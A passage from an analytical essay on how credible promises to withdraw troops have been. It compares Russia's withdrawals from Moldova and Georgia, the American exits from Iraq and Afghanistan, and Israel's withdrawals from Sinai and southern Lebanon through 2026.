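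The separatists obstructed the withdrawal, as the OSCE's ministers said. But they depended on Russia for gas and protection, and Russia had overcome their objections when it removed the heavy weapons. The obstruction gave Russia more time and made it harder to tell whether Russia was unable or unwilling to leave.

Russia's deadline for withdrawing from Moldova was about to pass when OSCE ministers met in Porto in December 2002. In the OSCE's Porto documents (2002), they welcomed Russia's commitment to leave as soon as it could, but described the new date, the end of 2003, as an "intention" that depended on "necessary conditions". The wording kept the commitment but no longer tied it to a firm date, and it did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. Moldova attached a statement that the conditions were purely technical and could not refer to political circumstances, and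 that everyone who negotiated the text had agreed to this. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Officially Repudiates Troop-Withdrawal Obligations on Moldova and Georgia* argues that Moscow could interpret "necessary conditions" at will, and that the OSCE had helped to gut its own decision. Moldova had little choice but to accept the wording, because without Russia's consent there would have been no text.

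Russia withheld that consent a year later. In November 2003 Moldova's president refused at the last moment to sign a settlement drafted in Moscow, which would have let Russian troops stay until as late as 2020. At the next ministerial meeting, in Maastricht that December, Russia rejected the final communiqué drawn up by the other 54 members, according to RFE/RL (2003), and the Dutch chairman issued it as a personal statement. In its reply, Russia referred to "Russia's so-called Istanbul commitments" (OSCE, 2003). By the end of the month the Transnistrian authorities had suspended the removal of arms until 8 January, Interfax reported in *OSCE Moldovan mission hopes suspension of Russian arms pullout temporary* (2003). The extended deadline passed during the suspension.

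Most of the ammunition that has left Moldova went between 2001 and 2004. Russia removed or destroyed about 22,000 tonnes in that period under OSCE monitoring, according to *Cobasna* (2026), by Moldova's Military Intelligence Agency and Security and Intelligence Service. The agencies put the remaining stock at the Cobasna depot, in northern Transnistria, at about 14,000 tonnes. Radio Moldova's *Moldova debunks Russian threat narrative over Cobasna depot* reports that 20,000 tonnes were recorded in 2006. The OSCE last visited the depot that year, so no inspector can confirm whether the other 6,000 tonnes left or where they went.

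Alexey Polishchuk of the Russian foreign ministry defended the troops' presence in May 2026 by saying that they keep the peace and guard the depot, and that withdrawal has to wait for progress on the Transnistrian conflict, which is "still a long way off" (Fakti's *Russian Foreign Ministry to Kalas on Transnistria* (2026)). Russian officials also describe the old ammunition as a potential regional disaster. The Moldovan agencies dispute this, calculating that only about 2,800 tonnes is explosive, spread over 42 separate stores, and that major damage from an accident would stay within two kilometres. They have an interest in that conclusion, although the comparison with Hiroshima that they reject came from Moldova's own Academy of Sciences in 2005. The head of the OSCE mission has said that some shells are too unsafe to move, which is a real technical obstacle, but he proposed destroying them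 on the spot, which would only require Russia to let the specialists in.

The Russian ambassador, Oleg Ozerov, said in June 2026 that Russia had never refused to withdraw, but would do so only under certain conditions and through the "5+2" talks. These include Moldova, Transnistria, the OSCE, Russia and Ukraine, with the European Union and the United States as observers. According to Gazeta.ru's *Названы условия вывода российских миротворцев из Приднестровья* (2026), the format has not worked since 2019, and Russia and Ukraine are now at war. Russia has thus made its withdrawal depend on talks that its invasion of Ukraine has made almost impossible to hold.

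Recent estimates of the force range from 1,000 to 2,500, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has given both figures, the lower in February 2025 and the higher in 2026. Moldpres' *Political analyst says withdrawal of Russian troops demilitarization of Transnistrian region priorities* describes most of the soldiers as local residents with Russian citizenship. *Moldova warns*, from the minor Ukrainian outlet RazomUA, says that no more than 300 come from Russia itself. If so, a withdrawal would largely mean disbanding the force in place, and an observer would need to check what happened to its weapons and chain of command as well as count departing trains.

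### Georgia: three bases returned and one disputed

Russia began to move equipment out of Vaziani in August 2000, with the United States and other Western countries paying most of the costs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Georgia Grapples with Russian 'Reinterpretations' of OSCE's Decisions* describes a Russian plan to narrow the promise by closing only part of the base and keeping the airfield. Georgia refused, and Russia handed over the whole site by the deadline.

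The deadline for Gudauta passed with Russian soldiers still there. Russia said that it had closed the base and that the remaining soldiers were peacekeepers. Georgia could not inspect the base itself because Gudauta is in Abkhazia, a breakaway region whose authorities wanted the Russians to stay. Georgia's parliament declared in July 2001 that Russia had violated the agreement (Parliament of Georgia (2001)). OSCE military experts visited in 2002, but Georgia said that it would regard the question as open until Russia allowed enough scrutiny and legally transferred the base. The Jamestown Foundation's *Gudauta Base and Unaccounted-for Treaty-Limited Equipment* recounts that Russia was still claiming full compliance at a treaty conference in Vienna in June 2007, where the American delegation raised Gudauta again.

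Russia promised only to negotiate over its bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki. The talks were supposed to end in 2000 but dragged on because Russia wanted many more years than Georgia would allow. In March 2005 the Georgian parliament threatened to treat the bases as unlawful from the start of 2006 unless Russia accepted a timetable. In May the two foreign ministers agreed that Russia would leave during 2008, and a 2006 treaty settled the details. Russia handed over Akhalkalaki in June 2007 and Batumi that November, both ahead of schedule.

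Russian troops returned in the war of August 2008, nine months after withdrawing, and advanced far into Georgia. Russia then recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, another breakaway region, as independent states. In 2010 it signed an agreement with the Abkhaz authorities to keep a base in Abkhazia for 49 years, which it put at Gudauta.

### Withholding the treaty

The revised treaty could take effect only when all 30 signatories had ratified it. NATO's members said they would not do this until Russia had kept its promises in Moldova and Georgia. This form of reciprocity was suited to a promiser that controlled its own compliance, because Russia had to act before it received anything. Iran had used the same sequence with Stalin, whose troops left before the Majlis voted on the oil concession he wanted.

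Russia had reason to want the revision, which loosened the limits on Russian armour near the Caucasus and, once in force, would let countries outside the original treaty join. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which entered NATO in 2004, were outside the treaty and so had no ceilings. Russia ratified the revision in 2004 and was still urging the others to follow in 2006.

Supporters of the linkage could argue that there was no other way to put pressure on Russia. Moldova and Georgia were too weak to penalize it, Russia could veto any OSCE censure, and no NATO government was likely to cut trade or risk a clash over a few thousand soldiers. Refusing to ratify required little sacrifice, and Russia could not block it. Ratifying while Russian troops stayed in Moldova uninvited would also have meant accepting a breach from the first day, because the treaty allows a state to station forces in another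 only with the host's consent.

However, linking ratification to withdrawal punished Russia by holding it to an old treaty it disliked, and Russia could end the punishment by leaving. In July 2007 President Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation, and that December Russia stopped exchanging data and receiving inspectors. Its stated reasons included NATO members' failure to ratify the adapted treaty, the Baltic states' absence from the treaty and American plans to send troops to Bulgaria and Romania. NATO members stopped sharing their own data with Russia in 2011. Russia completed its withdrawal from the treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO members suspended the treaty the same day. NATO had lost its inspections in Russia, and some Russian troops were still in Moldova.

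The linkage also gave Russia no credit for partial compliance. Suppose Russia valued ratification at 6, keeping its Georgian bases at 2 and keeping its troops in Transnistria at 7. It would then have had to give up 9 to gain 6, so the offer gave it no reason to leave either place. If half the benefit had followed the Georgian closures, Russia could have gained 3 by giving up 2. NATO proposed something similar in March 2008, when it offered to begin ratifying in parallel with further Russian steps, but Russia had already suspended the treaty.

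NATO had not firmly promised to ratify, either. In Maastricht its members said only that Russia's fulfilment of its commitments would "create the conditions" for them to "move forward on ratification". President Clinton had already announced at Istanbul that he would delay sending the treaty to the Senate because of Russia's war in Chechnya (PBS, 1999). A Russian official could reasonably have suspected that another objection would follow.

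The linkage alone probably did not destroy the treaty, though. Moldova and Georgia were among the 30 signatories, so either could have kept the revision from taking effect even if every NATO parliament had approved it, and the Jamestown Foundation quotes a Moldovan statement that made complete withdrawal a precondition. Russia would also still have disagreed with NATO over enlargement and missile defence after ratification. It had other motives for the step it took, and the linkage gave it a respectable argument.

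There is little evidence that linking ratification to withdrawal influenced Russia at all. Russia removed heavy weapons from Moldova and made its early cuts in Georgia while ratification still seemed within reach, which is consistent with the linkage having worked. But Russia handed over Batumi four months after Putin signed the decree suspending the treaty, so by then it had some other reason to leave.

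### Control of the ground

Outcomes differed less between the two countries than between territory the host government controlled and territory it did not. Georgia controlled the areas around Vaziani and Akhalkalaki, and from May 2004 also Batumi, when it ousted a local strongman who had welcomed the Russian garrison. At these bases it could refuse visas, hold up supplies and make daily life unpleasant, much as Egypt did to the British in the canal zone. Georgia could not do this at Gudauta, nor could Moldova at Cobasna. In both places the local authorities believed that their survival depended on the Russian troops.

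Russia also had more to lose in the separatist regions. Batumi and Akhalkalaki were ageing Soviet garrisons, while the troops in Transnistria and Abkhazia gave Moscow a say over whether Moldova and Georgia could regain those regions. The sites that were hardest for the hosts to put pressure on were also the most valuable to Russia, so it is impossible to tell from these five sites whether host pressure or value to Russia mattered more.

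Moldova has more leverage over Transnistria now than in 2002. Ukraine has closed its border with the region, so Russia can hardly rotate its troops. Free Russian gas has stopped, more than 80 per cent of the region's exports go to the European Union, and Moldova has withdrawn its customs privileges. President Maia Sandu has said that Moldova will not finance the region until the Russian troops leave. Moldova is again withholding a benefit, but from people who do not command the troops.

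Moldova's leaders disagree about whether to tie the withdrawal of Russian troops to a peace agreement on Ukraine. According to RazomUA, Sandu called in June 2026 for any such agreement to include it, while her foreign minister, Mihai Popșoi, told a European Parliament committee that this could harm the settlement. A paper on reintegration published by RFE/RL (2026) recommends keeping the withdrawal separate from talks on Transnistria's status as well, which would end the "synchronization" that Russia has insisted on since 1994. On 2 December Moldova's defence ministry announced that 16 countries had signed a declaration containing Moldova's demand for an unconditional withdrawal (Kyiv Independent, *Moldova's call for Russian troop withdrawal from Transnistria included in regional defense*, 2026). Russia, which had accepted those terms in 1999, did not sign it.

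## American withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan: a fixed date and a conditional one

The United States has tried both a fixed date and a date with a condition. In November 2008 it promised Iraq's government that it would withdraw all its troops by 31 December 2011, and the last of them left thirteen days early. In February 2020 it promised the Taliban, whom it had driven from power in Afghanistan in 2001, that it would withdraw within fourteen months if they stopped terrorist groups from using the country. American officials concluded that the Taliban had not done so, but the troops left anyway, four months late.

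| | Iraq, signed 2008 | Doha, signed 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 31 December 2011 | About 1 May 2021 |
| Condition | None | Taliban action against terrorist groups, for the last 8,600 troops |
| Judge of the condition | None needed | None named, so Washington judged for itself |
| Who could see a breach | Everyone | Everyone if troops stayed, mainly intelligence agencies if the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda |
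| What staying would have cost | Iraqi consent and the troops' legal protection | Renewed Taliban attacks |
| Last troops left | 18 December 2011 | 30 August 2021 |

### Iraq: a permission that ran out

President George W. Bush preferred to withdraw American troops as Iraqi forces became able to replace them, rather than by a fixed date. That would have left much of the decision to American commanders. But the United Nations mandate for foreign troops in Iraq was due to end on 31 December 2008, and after that the troops would need Iraq's consent to stay.

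Miller (2020) recounts the bargaining in *Withdrawal Deadlines in War*. In May 2008 Iraq's vice president, Tariq al-Hashimi, told American officials that no agreement could win political support in Iraq without a timeline. In July the prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, endorsed presidential candidate Barack Obama's sixteen-month timetable. Washington offered 2015, Maliki suggested 2010, and Washington then moved to 2011. Bush accepted a firm date only when his ambassador in Baghdad advised him that the talks would otherwise fail.

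Article 24 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Iraq* (2008) unconditionally required all American forces to leave Iraqi territory by the end of 2011. It also required combat troops to leave the cities earlier, once Iraqi forces had taken full responsibility for security in a province, but no later than 30 June 2009. Iraqi progress could therefore speed up the withdrawal from the cities, but a lack of progress could not delay it past that date.

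Many American officials did not expect the final date to hold. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, thought that up to 40,000 troops might stay beyond 2011, and senior officers widely assumed that the two governments would change the plan at the last minute. The agreement allowed amendments only if both sides consented in writing, so when the United States asked in 2011 to be released from its promise, it needed Iraq to agree.

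The obstacle was legal immunity. Under Article 12, American soldiers answered to American courts for anything they did on base or on duty. Iraqi courts had primary jurisdiction only over grave, premeditated crimes committed off base and off duty, and American authorities certified whether a soldier had been on duty. This protection and the troops' permission to be in the country both expired with the agreement after three years. Any soldier who stayed into 2012 without a new agreement could have been tried in an Iraqi court for an act committed under orders.

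American commanders first recommended keeping 20,000 to 40,000 troops. Obama, by now president, settled on 10,000 in June 2011 and then considered fewer. His administration insisted that Iraq's parliament approve the troops' immunity, because a promise from Maliki alone might not bind Iraqi courts. In October the leaders of the main Iraqi parties said they would accept American trainers, but without immunity. On 21 October Obama announced that all the troops would come home.

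Iraq could not have driven out the American army, but it did not need to, because the army's permission to stay lapsed unless Iraqi politicians voted to renew it. Few of them wanted their names on such a vote. Ilan Goldenberg, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had predicted that asking for an extension would be "tantamount to political suicide" for an Iraqi government. The American president had more freedom because he could conclude such agreements on his own authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iraq Withdrawal/Status of Forces Agreement*. Iraq's refusal also made staying less attractive to the United States, since its soldiers would have risked trial in Iraqi courts. In the failing case from the first section, A stood to gain 10 by breaking its promise and to lose 9. If that risk had cut the gain to 8, A would have left.

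This gave Iraq only partial control. British troops stayed in the Suez Canal zone for years after Egypt denounced the treaty that allowed them there, and the United States could have done the same in Iraq if it had been willing to treat the Iraqi government as an enemy. It is also unclear how much Obama wanted to stay. Miller cites a scholar who found that the administration planned in detail only for total withdrawal while it was still negotiating. When American troops returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had captured Mosul, Washington accepted an exchange of diplomatic notes as legal protection and did not require a parliamentary vote. That first deployment involved only a few hundred advisers in an emergency, so it doesn't prove that the same method would have worked in 2011. But it suggests that immunity depended on how much legal risk Washington would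 accept in order to stay.

### Doha: what was conditional, and who judged

The Doha agreement had two stages. In the first, the United States would cut its force to 8,600 and leave five bases within 135 days, with no conditions attached, according to the text in the UN Security Council's *Agreement for Bringing Peace to Afghanistan* (2020). About 13,000 American troops were in the country at the time, according to PBS's *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020), so Washington had agreed to withdraw about a third of them whatever the Taliban did.

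The remaining troops would leave over the next nine and a half months if the Taliban showed "commitment and action" on their own obligations. The Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda or anyone else use Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. They would prevent such groups from recruiting, training and raising money, and would not host them or give them visas or passports. They did not explicitly promise to break with al-Qaeda or expel its members, so a Taliban commander could shelter an al-Qaeda veteran and maintain that the man threatened nobody. Al-Qaeda had not signed the agreement, a problem that also arises with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

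The published text also did not oblige the Taliban to stop fighting the Afghan government. A ceasefire was only "an item on the agenda" for talks between Afghans, which were to open on 10 March 2020. By November the Taliban had carried out 13,000 attacks since the signing, according to The Soufan Center's *How Will a U.S. Drawdown Impact Afghanistan?* (2020). American officials said that the Taliban had also agreed to reduce violence, but the public could not check this because Washington had classified two annexes, which members of Congress could read only in a secure room. Press reports said that these annexes listed kinds of attack that each side would avoid. If so, the public could not tell which attacks were breaches, and neither side faced much of an audience cost for one.

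Washington also promised to work for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners by 10 March, but it did not control their release, because the Afghan government held them and was not a party to the agreement. That government resisted, and the talks between Afghans began only on 12 September. The fourteen-month timetable did not change, so the Afghans had less than eight months to settle the war before the Americans were due to leave.

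The published text named nobody to judge whether the Taliban had complied. The Daily Signal's *US, Taliban Sign Peace Deal for Afghanistan*, an American commentary, took it for granted that the last troops would leave "if the U.S. assesses" that the Taliban were doing their part. By the reasoning in the first section, a promiser that judges its own condition will find reasons to stay, as Britain did in Egypt. American officials had such reasons to hand:

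- In September 2020 Zalmay Khalilzad, who had negotiated the agreement, told Congress that the Taliban had taken some positive steps on terrorism but still had some distance to go.
- In January 2021 the Treasury reported to the Pentagon's inspector general that al-Qaeda was gaining strength under the Taliban's protection. Later that month the Pentagon's spokesman said that the Taliban were not meeting their commitments.
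- In September 2021, after the withdrawal, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, testified that the Taliban had kept one of their seven conditions, which was to refrain from attacking American forces, and had not fully honoured any other.

Yet the United States kept withdrawing troops. In November 2020, The Soufan Center described the Taliban and al-Qaeda as still cooperating closely. That month the Pentagon announced a cut from 4,500 troops to 2,500 by 15 January (Roeber, Agha and Davies 2020, *Fear, uncertainty meet US troop withdrawal announcement in Afghanistan*). President Trump wanted to end the war, and the Taliban knew it. By Myerson's subtraction, the condition therefore gave them little incentive to comply. If, for example, they thought the Americans would leave with probability 0.9 if they complied and 0.8 if they did not, complying would raise the chance of a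 departure by only 0.1, a weak reason to give up an old ally.

President Biden, who took office in January 2021, could have declared the Taliban in breach and stayed, but in April he decided to leave without conditions. The withdrawal would begin on 1 May, the original deadline for completing it, and end by 11 September. An official who briefed reporters said that a conditions-based approach would mean staying in Afghanistan forever. Biden also argued that the Taliban would resume attacks on American troops if he kept them there. In July he brought the end date forward to 31 August.

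Biden thus deferred the withdrawal by four months and set a new date without conditions. The Taliban protested that the delay freed them from their own commitments, but they mostly left the departing soldiers alone. They attacked the Afghan army instead, took one province after another, and entered Kabul on 15 August. The United States then needed time to evacuate its citizens and Afghan allies from an airport that the Taliban surrounded. When Biden's allies urged him to stay past 31 August, the Taliban refused and warned of consequences. They had been waiting for the Americans to leave and could now enforce the date. The last aircraft took off a minute before midnight on 30 August.

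The Taliban's counter-terrorism guarantee was supposed to outlast the withdrawal, but the United States gave up its main means of enforcing it when its troops left. In July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, at a house in Kabul, and the American government accused the Taliban of grossly violating the Doha agreement. It could no longer respond by keeping troops in place, but it could still withhold diplomatic recognition and about $7 billion of Afghan central bank reserves that it had frozen in 2021. These penalties had not deterred the Taliban, or at least those members who sheltered al-Zawahiri.

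### What each kind of promise invites

A fixed date is easy to check and leaves the promiser little room for excuses, so Iraqis could believe that the Americans would leave. But insurgents who know the date can save their fighters until then, and local soldiers who expect to lose foreign support may make deals with the insurgents. Obama set deadlines in Afghanistan partly because he hoped they would push Afghan leaders and troops to improve faster. Miller found little evidence that they did, and argued that they cut training short.

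When a withdrawal depends on conditions, the opponent doesn't know how long to wait but has reason to doubt that the troops will ever leave. Fighters who expect the foreigners to stay regardless have no reason to keep their side of the bargain. The local government may not try very hard to meet the conditions if its failures keep foreign troops there to protect it.

Keeping a withdrawal date secret does not solve this problem. By 1971 President Nixon privately intended to have American troops out of Vietnam around the November 1972 election, but he refused to announce a timetable because he thought doing so would weaken him in the peace talks. The North Vietnamese could still see the American force shrinking from its peak of about 545,000. Miller argues that the withdrawals probably encouraged them to hold out, and the United States eventually dropped its demand that northern troops leave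 South Vietnam.

Miller concludes from Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan that deadlines undermine military operations and do little to sustain public support. He suspects that governments set them to lose gracefully, by leaving some time between their own departure and their ally's defeat. His three cases cannot settle the question, because each combines a deadline with a disappointing result, and governments tend to set deadlines in wars that are already going badly. He accepts that the causes in each case were complex, and that a slower exit from Vietnam might also have ended badly. Testing his conclusion would require comparing places that foreign troops handed over or left at different times within the same war.

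### Violence before and after the handovers

Afghanistan provided such a test between 2011 and 2014, when the NATO-led force handed responsibility for security to Afghan forces and then withdrew most of its troops. Afghan leaders announced in five rounds which districts would be handed over. Foreign troops stayed for a time to advise and support Afghan forces, and their bases closed later. *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) studied both steps using declassified military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks and a NATO survey of about 370,000 Afghans.

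To measure the effect of the handover, they compared districts that had passed to Afghan control with districts that had not, before and after the change. Attacks and other incidents with casualties fell by about 0.12 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures vary. Gunfights and other direct attacks fell by 0.1 of a standard deviation, and roadside bombings by 0.075. Residents were more likely to report that security had improved, but they did not change their view of who controlled their area, which suggests that the Taliban had not lost ground.

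Base closures were harder to study because commanders might have closed bases first where they expected calm, which may be why a simple comparison showed no effect on violence. Heavy equipment had to leave by air through ten hubs that could handle large cargo aircraft, so remote bases tended to close first. Fetzer and colleagues therefore used each district's travel distance to the nearest hub to predict when its bases closed. Violence rose by 0.4 to 0.7 of a standard deviation after the predicted closures, which more than cancelled the earlier fall and left a net increase of about 0.3. Survey respondents also reported worse security and a stronger Taliban.

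The method works only if distance from a hub affected violence after 2011 solely through troop departures. Fetzer and colleagues controlled for distance to ordinary airports and to provincial borders, since the Taliban might have been moving towards towns anyway. They could identify the district and closing date for only 170 of the 338 main bases on their list, and probably missed many that the army had demolished.

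They argue that the pattern arose because the Taliban were lying low. In their model, a local Taliban group is either strong or weak, and NATO cannot tell which. NATO stands back while Afghan forces take over, watches the level of violence, and then decides whether to keep its troops there. If a strong group attacks at once, it gains 1 but reveals its strength, and NATO stays and suppresses it. If it keeps quiet, it gains nothing at first, but NATO leaves and the group can then attack freely. The group keeps quiet because it cares most about the period after the withdrawal, which makes the later attack worth more than 1 to it.

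A weak group also stays quiet, so NATO cannot tell from the calm whether the group is strong. Suppose the chance that it is strong is 0.4, an attack after the withdrawal would mean a loss of 1 for NATO, and keeping troops there would mean a loss of 0.6. NATO then leaves, because its expected loss from leaving is 0.4, which is less than 0.6. An attack before the withdrawal would have shown that the group was strong, so NATO would have expected a loss of 1 from leaving and would have stayed.

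Fetzer and colleagues warn that insurgents may wait out a long, announced timetable. But in their model, the Taliban exploit a condition, because NATO leaves a district when it looks calm and the Taliban can make it look calm by attacking less. If NATO were certain to leave on a fixed date, a strong group would lose nothing by attacking beforehand, and the model would predict no lull unless the group wanted to save its strength. NATO described the actual withdrawal as based on conditions, but it had also set the end of 2014 as the finishing date, and its leaders called the process irreversible. In July 2013 the Pentagon reported that Afghan forces were performing effectively in the field, citing as evidence a calm that the Taliban may have created.

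The violence data cannot show what Taliban commanders intended. Fetzer and colleagues tested whether Afghan forces had done better for a time because foreign troops were still backing them, and found no sign of it. They also rejected the idea that attacks fell because there were fewer foreigners to attack, since attacks rose when the foreigners left altogether. But violence may have dropped because foreign soldiers stopped leading patrols, then risen because Afghan units lost the nearby base that had protected them. Either way, the study's results do not show that a later withdrawal would have gone better, because the Taliban might have lain low for longer.

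They see the same sequence in the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, which ended in 1989, and in Iraq. American combat troops left Iraq's cities in 2009. Violence fell sharply while 50,000 troops remained, then rose again around the final departure in December 2011. By 2014 the Islamic State had taken Mosul. The comparisons are brief, and much else had changed in Iraq. For instance, Maliki had cut funds for the Sunni militias that had helped defeat the insurgents.

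### Debate at home and attacks abroad

American politicians have often claimed that even talking about withdrawal emboldens insurgents. Iyengar and Monten (2008), in *Is there an 'emboldenment' effect?*, tested this by comparing Iraqi provinces with more and less access to American news. They found that insurgent attacks increased by 7 to 10 per cent after a surge of public statements critical of the war, and that the effect faded within a month. They later compared districts by access to satellite television and found no increase in attacks on either soldiers or civilians. But this second test could reliably detect only differences of more than about 20 per cent, so it could have missed an effect as small as the first.

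Neither test concerned an announced departure. In Afghanistan, violence fell after the announcements that districts would be handed over, whereas under the emboldenment argument it should have risen in the short run. Insurgents may have reason to attack while a foreign government is still deciding whether to leave, to press it to go, and to hold back once it has begun to withdraw. The Taliban's conduct after Doha fits this pattern. They killed no American soldier in combat between the signing of the agreement and the fall of Kabul, but they fought the Afghan government throughout.

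## Israeli withdrawals from Sinai and Lebanon: who decides that the condition is met

In a 1979 treaty, Israel promised Egypt that it would leave the Sinai peninsula within three years. It finished on the last permitted day, except for a strip of beach that it handed over in 1989 after arbitration. In November 2024 it promised to leave southern Lebanon within sixty days, but it kept troops on five hilltops. In June 2026, after another war, it promised to leave once Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Shiite party and militia, had disarmed. Hezbollah did not sign that agreement, and in early December 2026 Israeli troops still held a strip of Lebanon up to about ten kilometres deep.

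### Sinai: dates and visible acts

Israel captured Sinai from Egypt in 1967. The treaty the two countries signed in Washington on 26 March 1979 set dates for Israel's withdrawal, and Egypt's obligations followed the same schedule.

| Date | What Israel gave | What Egypt gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979, on ratification | The start of a withdrawal in steps | An end to the state of war, and passage for Israeli ships through the Suez Canal |
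| January 1980 | The western two-thirds of Sinai, with its oil fields | Diplomatic relations and an end to the economic boycott, within weeks |
| 25 April 1982 | The rest, with its air bases and settlements | Lasting limits on Egyptian forces in Sinai |

Anyone could tell whether Egypt had done its part without judging its stability or good faith, because its obligations were visible acts, such as sending an ambassador to Israel, and the Egyptian government controlled all of them. Egypt opened relations while Israel still held a third of the Sinai, but Egypt had already regained the other two-thirds.

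After Israel left Sinai, limits on Egyptian forces there protected it. Egypt could keep one division of up to 22,000 soldiers near the canal, 4,000 border guards in central Sinai and only police in the east. Egyptian tanks would have had to cross more than 100 kilometres of desert closed to them before they could threaten Israel, which gave Israel a long time to respond.

The treaty assigned the monitoring to the United Nations, but Soviet opposition kept the Security Council from providing a force. President Carter had promised a substitute, and in August 1981 Egypt, Israel and the United States created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). The three governments pay for it in equal shares, according to TRT Haber's *Haaretz*, a Turkish summary of an Israeli newspaper report. Neither Egypt nor Israel can dismiss the MFO alone, whereas in May 1967 UN peacekeepers left Sinai at Egypt's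 request, and war followed within weeks.

The United States also gave both countries a reason to carry out the treaty. It provided about $4.8 billion in extra loans and grants, part of which paid for two air bases in the Negev desert to replace those Israel was giving up. It also promised to support Israel if Egypt broke the treaty, but only as it considered appropriate.

Israel's promise to leave Sinai came under strain just before the last stage of the withdrawal. In October 1981 Islamist soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat, who had signed the treaty for Egypt, and Israel could not be sure that his successor would keep to it. Israeli settlers and their supporters barricaded themselves in the town of Yamit, and soldiers had to drag them out. Israel still left on time. If it had stayed, it would have kept a third of Sinai but lost its peace with Egypt, which had the strongest Arab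 army, and damaged relations with its main arms supplier.

After April 1982 Egypt had almost nothing left to receive from Israel, and it cut back diplomatic relations, the part of the bargain that was easiest to reverse. It recalled its ambassador that September, after Israel invaded Lebanon, and did not send one back for four years. But it kept its tanks out of eastern Sinai, where observers would have seen them quickly and Israel could have responded by sending its army back.

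Israel had not left Taba, about a square kilometre of shore beside the resort of Eilat, where an Israeli company was building a hotel. The treaty adopted the old border between Egypt and British-ruled Palestine, but the two sides disagreed about where some of the border pillars had stood. The treaty provided for conciliation or arbitration if talks failed, and Israel's coalition government argued for years over which to accept. One of Egypt's conditions for sending its ambassador back to Israel was progress on Taba. In September 1986 the two governments agreed to arbitrate, and the ambassador returned.

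The five arbitrators could choose only between the locations that Egypt and Israel proposed for each boundary pillar. In September 1988 they voted four to one for Egypt's location of the pillar that determined who got Taba, and Israel left in March 1989. The question suited a court because the answer depended on old maps and surveys, and neither side could change it by what it did during the hearings.

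### Lebanon: sixty days and five hilltops

The truce that began on 27 November 2024 ended more than a year of fighting between Israel and Hezbollah. According to PA-X, a database of peace agreements, it required Lebanon to prevent armed groups from attacking Israel, and Israel to stop offensive operations. In the text, reproduced in Al-Jareeda's *Announcement of a Cessation of Hostilities* (2024), the United States and France list steps to which the Israeli and Lebanese governments "are committed". Israel had sixty days to withdraw in phases while the Lebanese army moved into the south.

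Since the two armies were to move together, neither had to go first. In January 2025, as the deadline approached, Israel argued that the Lebanese army was deploying too slowly and kept its own troops in place. Washington announced an extension to 18 February. On that day Israel left the border villages but kept five hilltops, which it said it needed to protect its towns. The committee that monitored the truce, chaired by an American general, could not order anyone to leave. A United Nations report found that the withdrawal had made no progress up to 20 February 2026, with Israel still holding the five positions and two "buffer zones".

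Lebanon had meanwhile begun to carry out its part. Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon* (2026), an opinion article, recounts that the cabinet decided in August 2025 that only the state could hold weapons. In January 2026 the army announced that it had largely completed the first phase, south of the river Litani, although it could not enter some places. On 2 March, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Hezbollah fired drones and missiles at northern Israel. Hezbollah could have fired from north of the river, which the army's announcement did not cover, but Israelis now had little reason to accept Lebanon's certification of disarmament. Israel pushed deeper into Lebanon, and by the end of June the fighting had killed more than 4,250 people there, according to Lebanese health officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the fraught Israel-Lebanon accord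 that critics say was built to fail*.

### The framework of June 2026

Several ceasefires came first, and Hezbollah signed none of them. The 3 June ceasefire depended on Hezbollah ceasing all fire and on the removal of its fighters from south of the Litani, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Joint Statement* (2026). On 26 June Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework in Washington (reprinted in Center for Israel Education, 2026). It excludes both Iran and Hezbollah, although a separate American–Iranian memorandum that month had covered the fighting in Lebanon.

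Under the framework, the Lebanese army is to restore the state's authority over the whole country. Israel will "progressively redeploy" as the army verifiably disarms Hezbollah and every other armed group. The framework sets no timetable. The process starts in two pilot zones, where the army takes over, displaced people return and reconstruction begins once someone has confirmed that no armed group remains. Israel and Lebanon must agree on each further zone, so Israel can refuse the next step without breaking any promise.

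The text supports two readings of the condition. Article 3 makes the pilot zones the mechanism for phased withdrawals, which suggests that Israel would withdraw from each area once it is cleared. Article 5 links the end of Israel's presence to the disarmament of armed groups "in all of Lebanon". Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, takes the second reading. He said in November that Israel would not pull back until Hezbollah had disarmed throughout the country (JNS's *Katz*). On that reading, Lebanon could clear every village in the south and still not meet the condition.

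L'Orient Today's *The Lebanon-Israel 'Security' annex agreement revealed* (2026) authenticated an unpublished security annex that sets out four steps for each zone. The Lebanese army removes fighters, weapons and tunnels, an outside body accepted by both Israel and Lebanon verifies this, the army takes sole control, and reconstruction follows. A Military Coordination Group for Lebanon, which the two countries set up with American participation, manages the process around the clock. The three governments settle any dispute through talks. The annex has no provision for what happens if they cannot agree on a verifier or if talks fail.

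### The pilot zones

Amori and Demir (2026) reported that in early July Israel had not yet begun to withdraw, and that it wanted guarantees about the Lebanese deployment and the monitoring before withdrawing. On 9 July Katz said of staying in Lebanon, "we do not need permission to remain" (i24NEWS's *Katz* (2026)).

The State Department announced on 20 July that the pilot had started in the villages of Froun, Srifa and Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh. Lebanese officials told Prentis (2026, *US says Israeli withdrawal from south Lebanon 'pilot zones' has begun*) that two of them had contained no Israeli troops. A Lebanese security source had already complained in *'We never left'* (Homsi, 2026) that Israel was agreeing to leave an area it "never invaded". Israeli forces did leave Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh, and Lebanese soldiers moved in (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli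 withdrawal, official says*).

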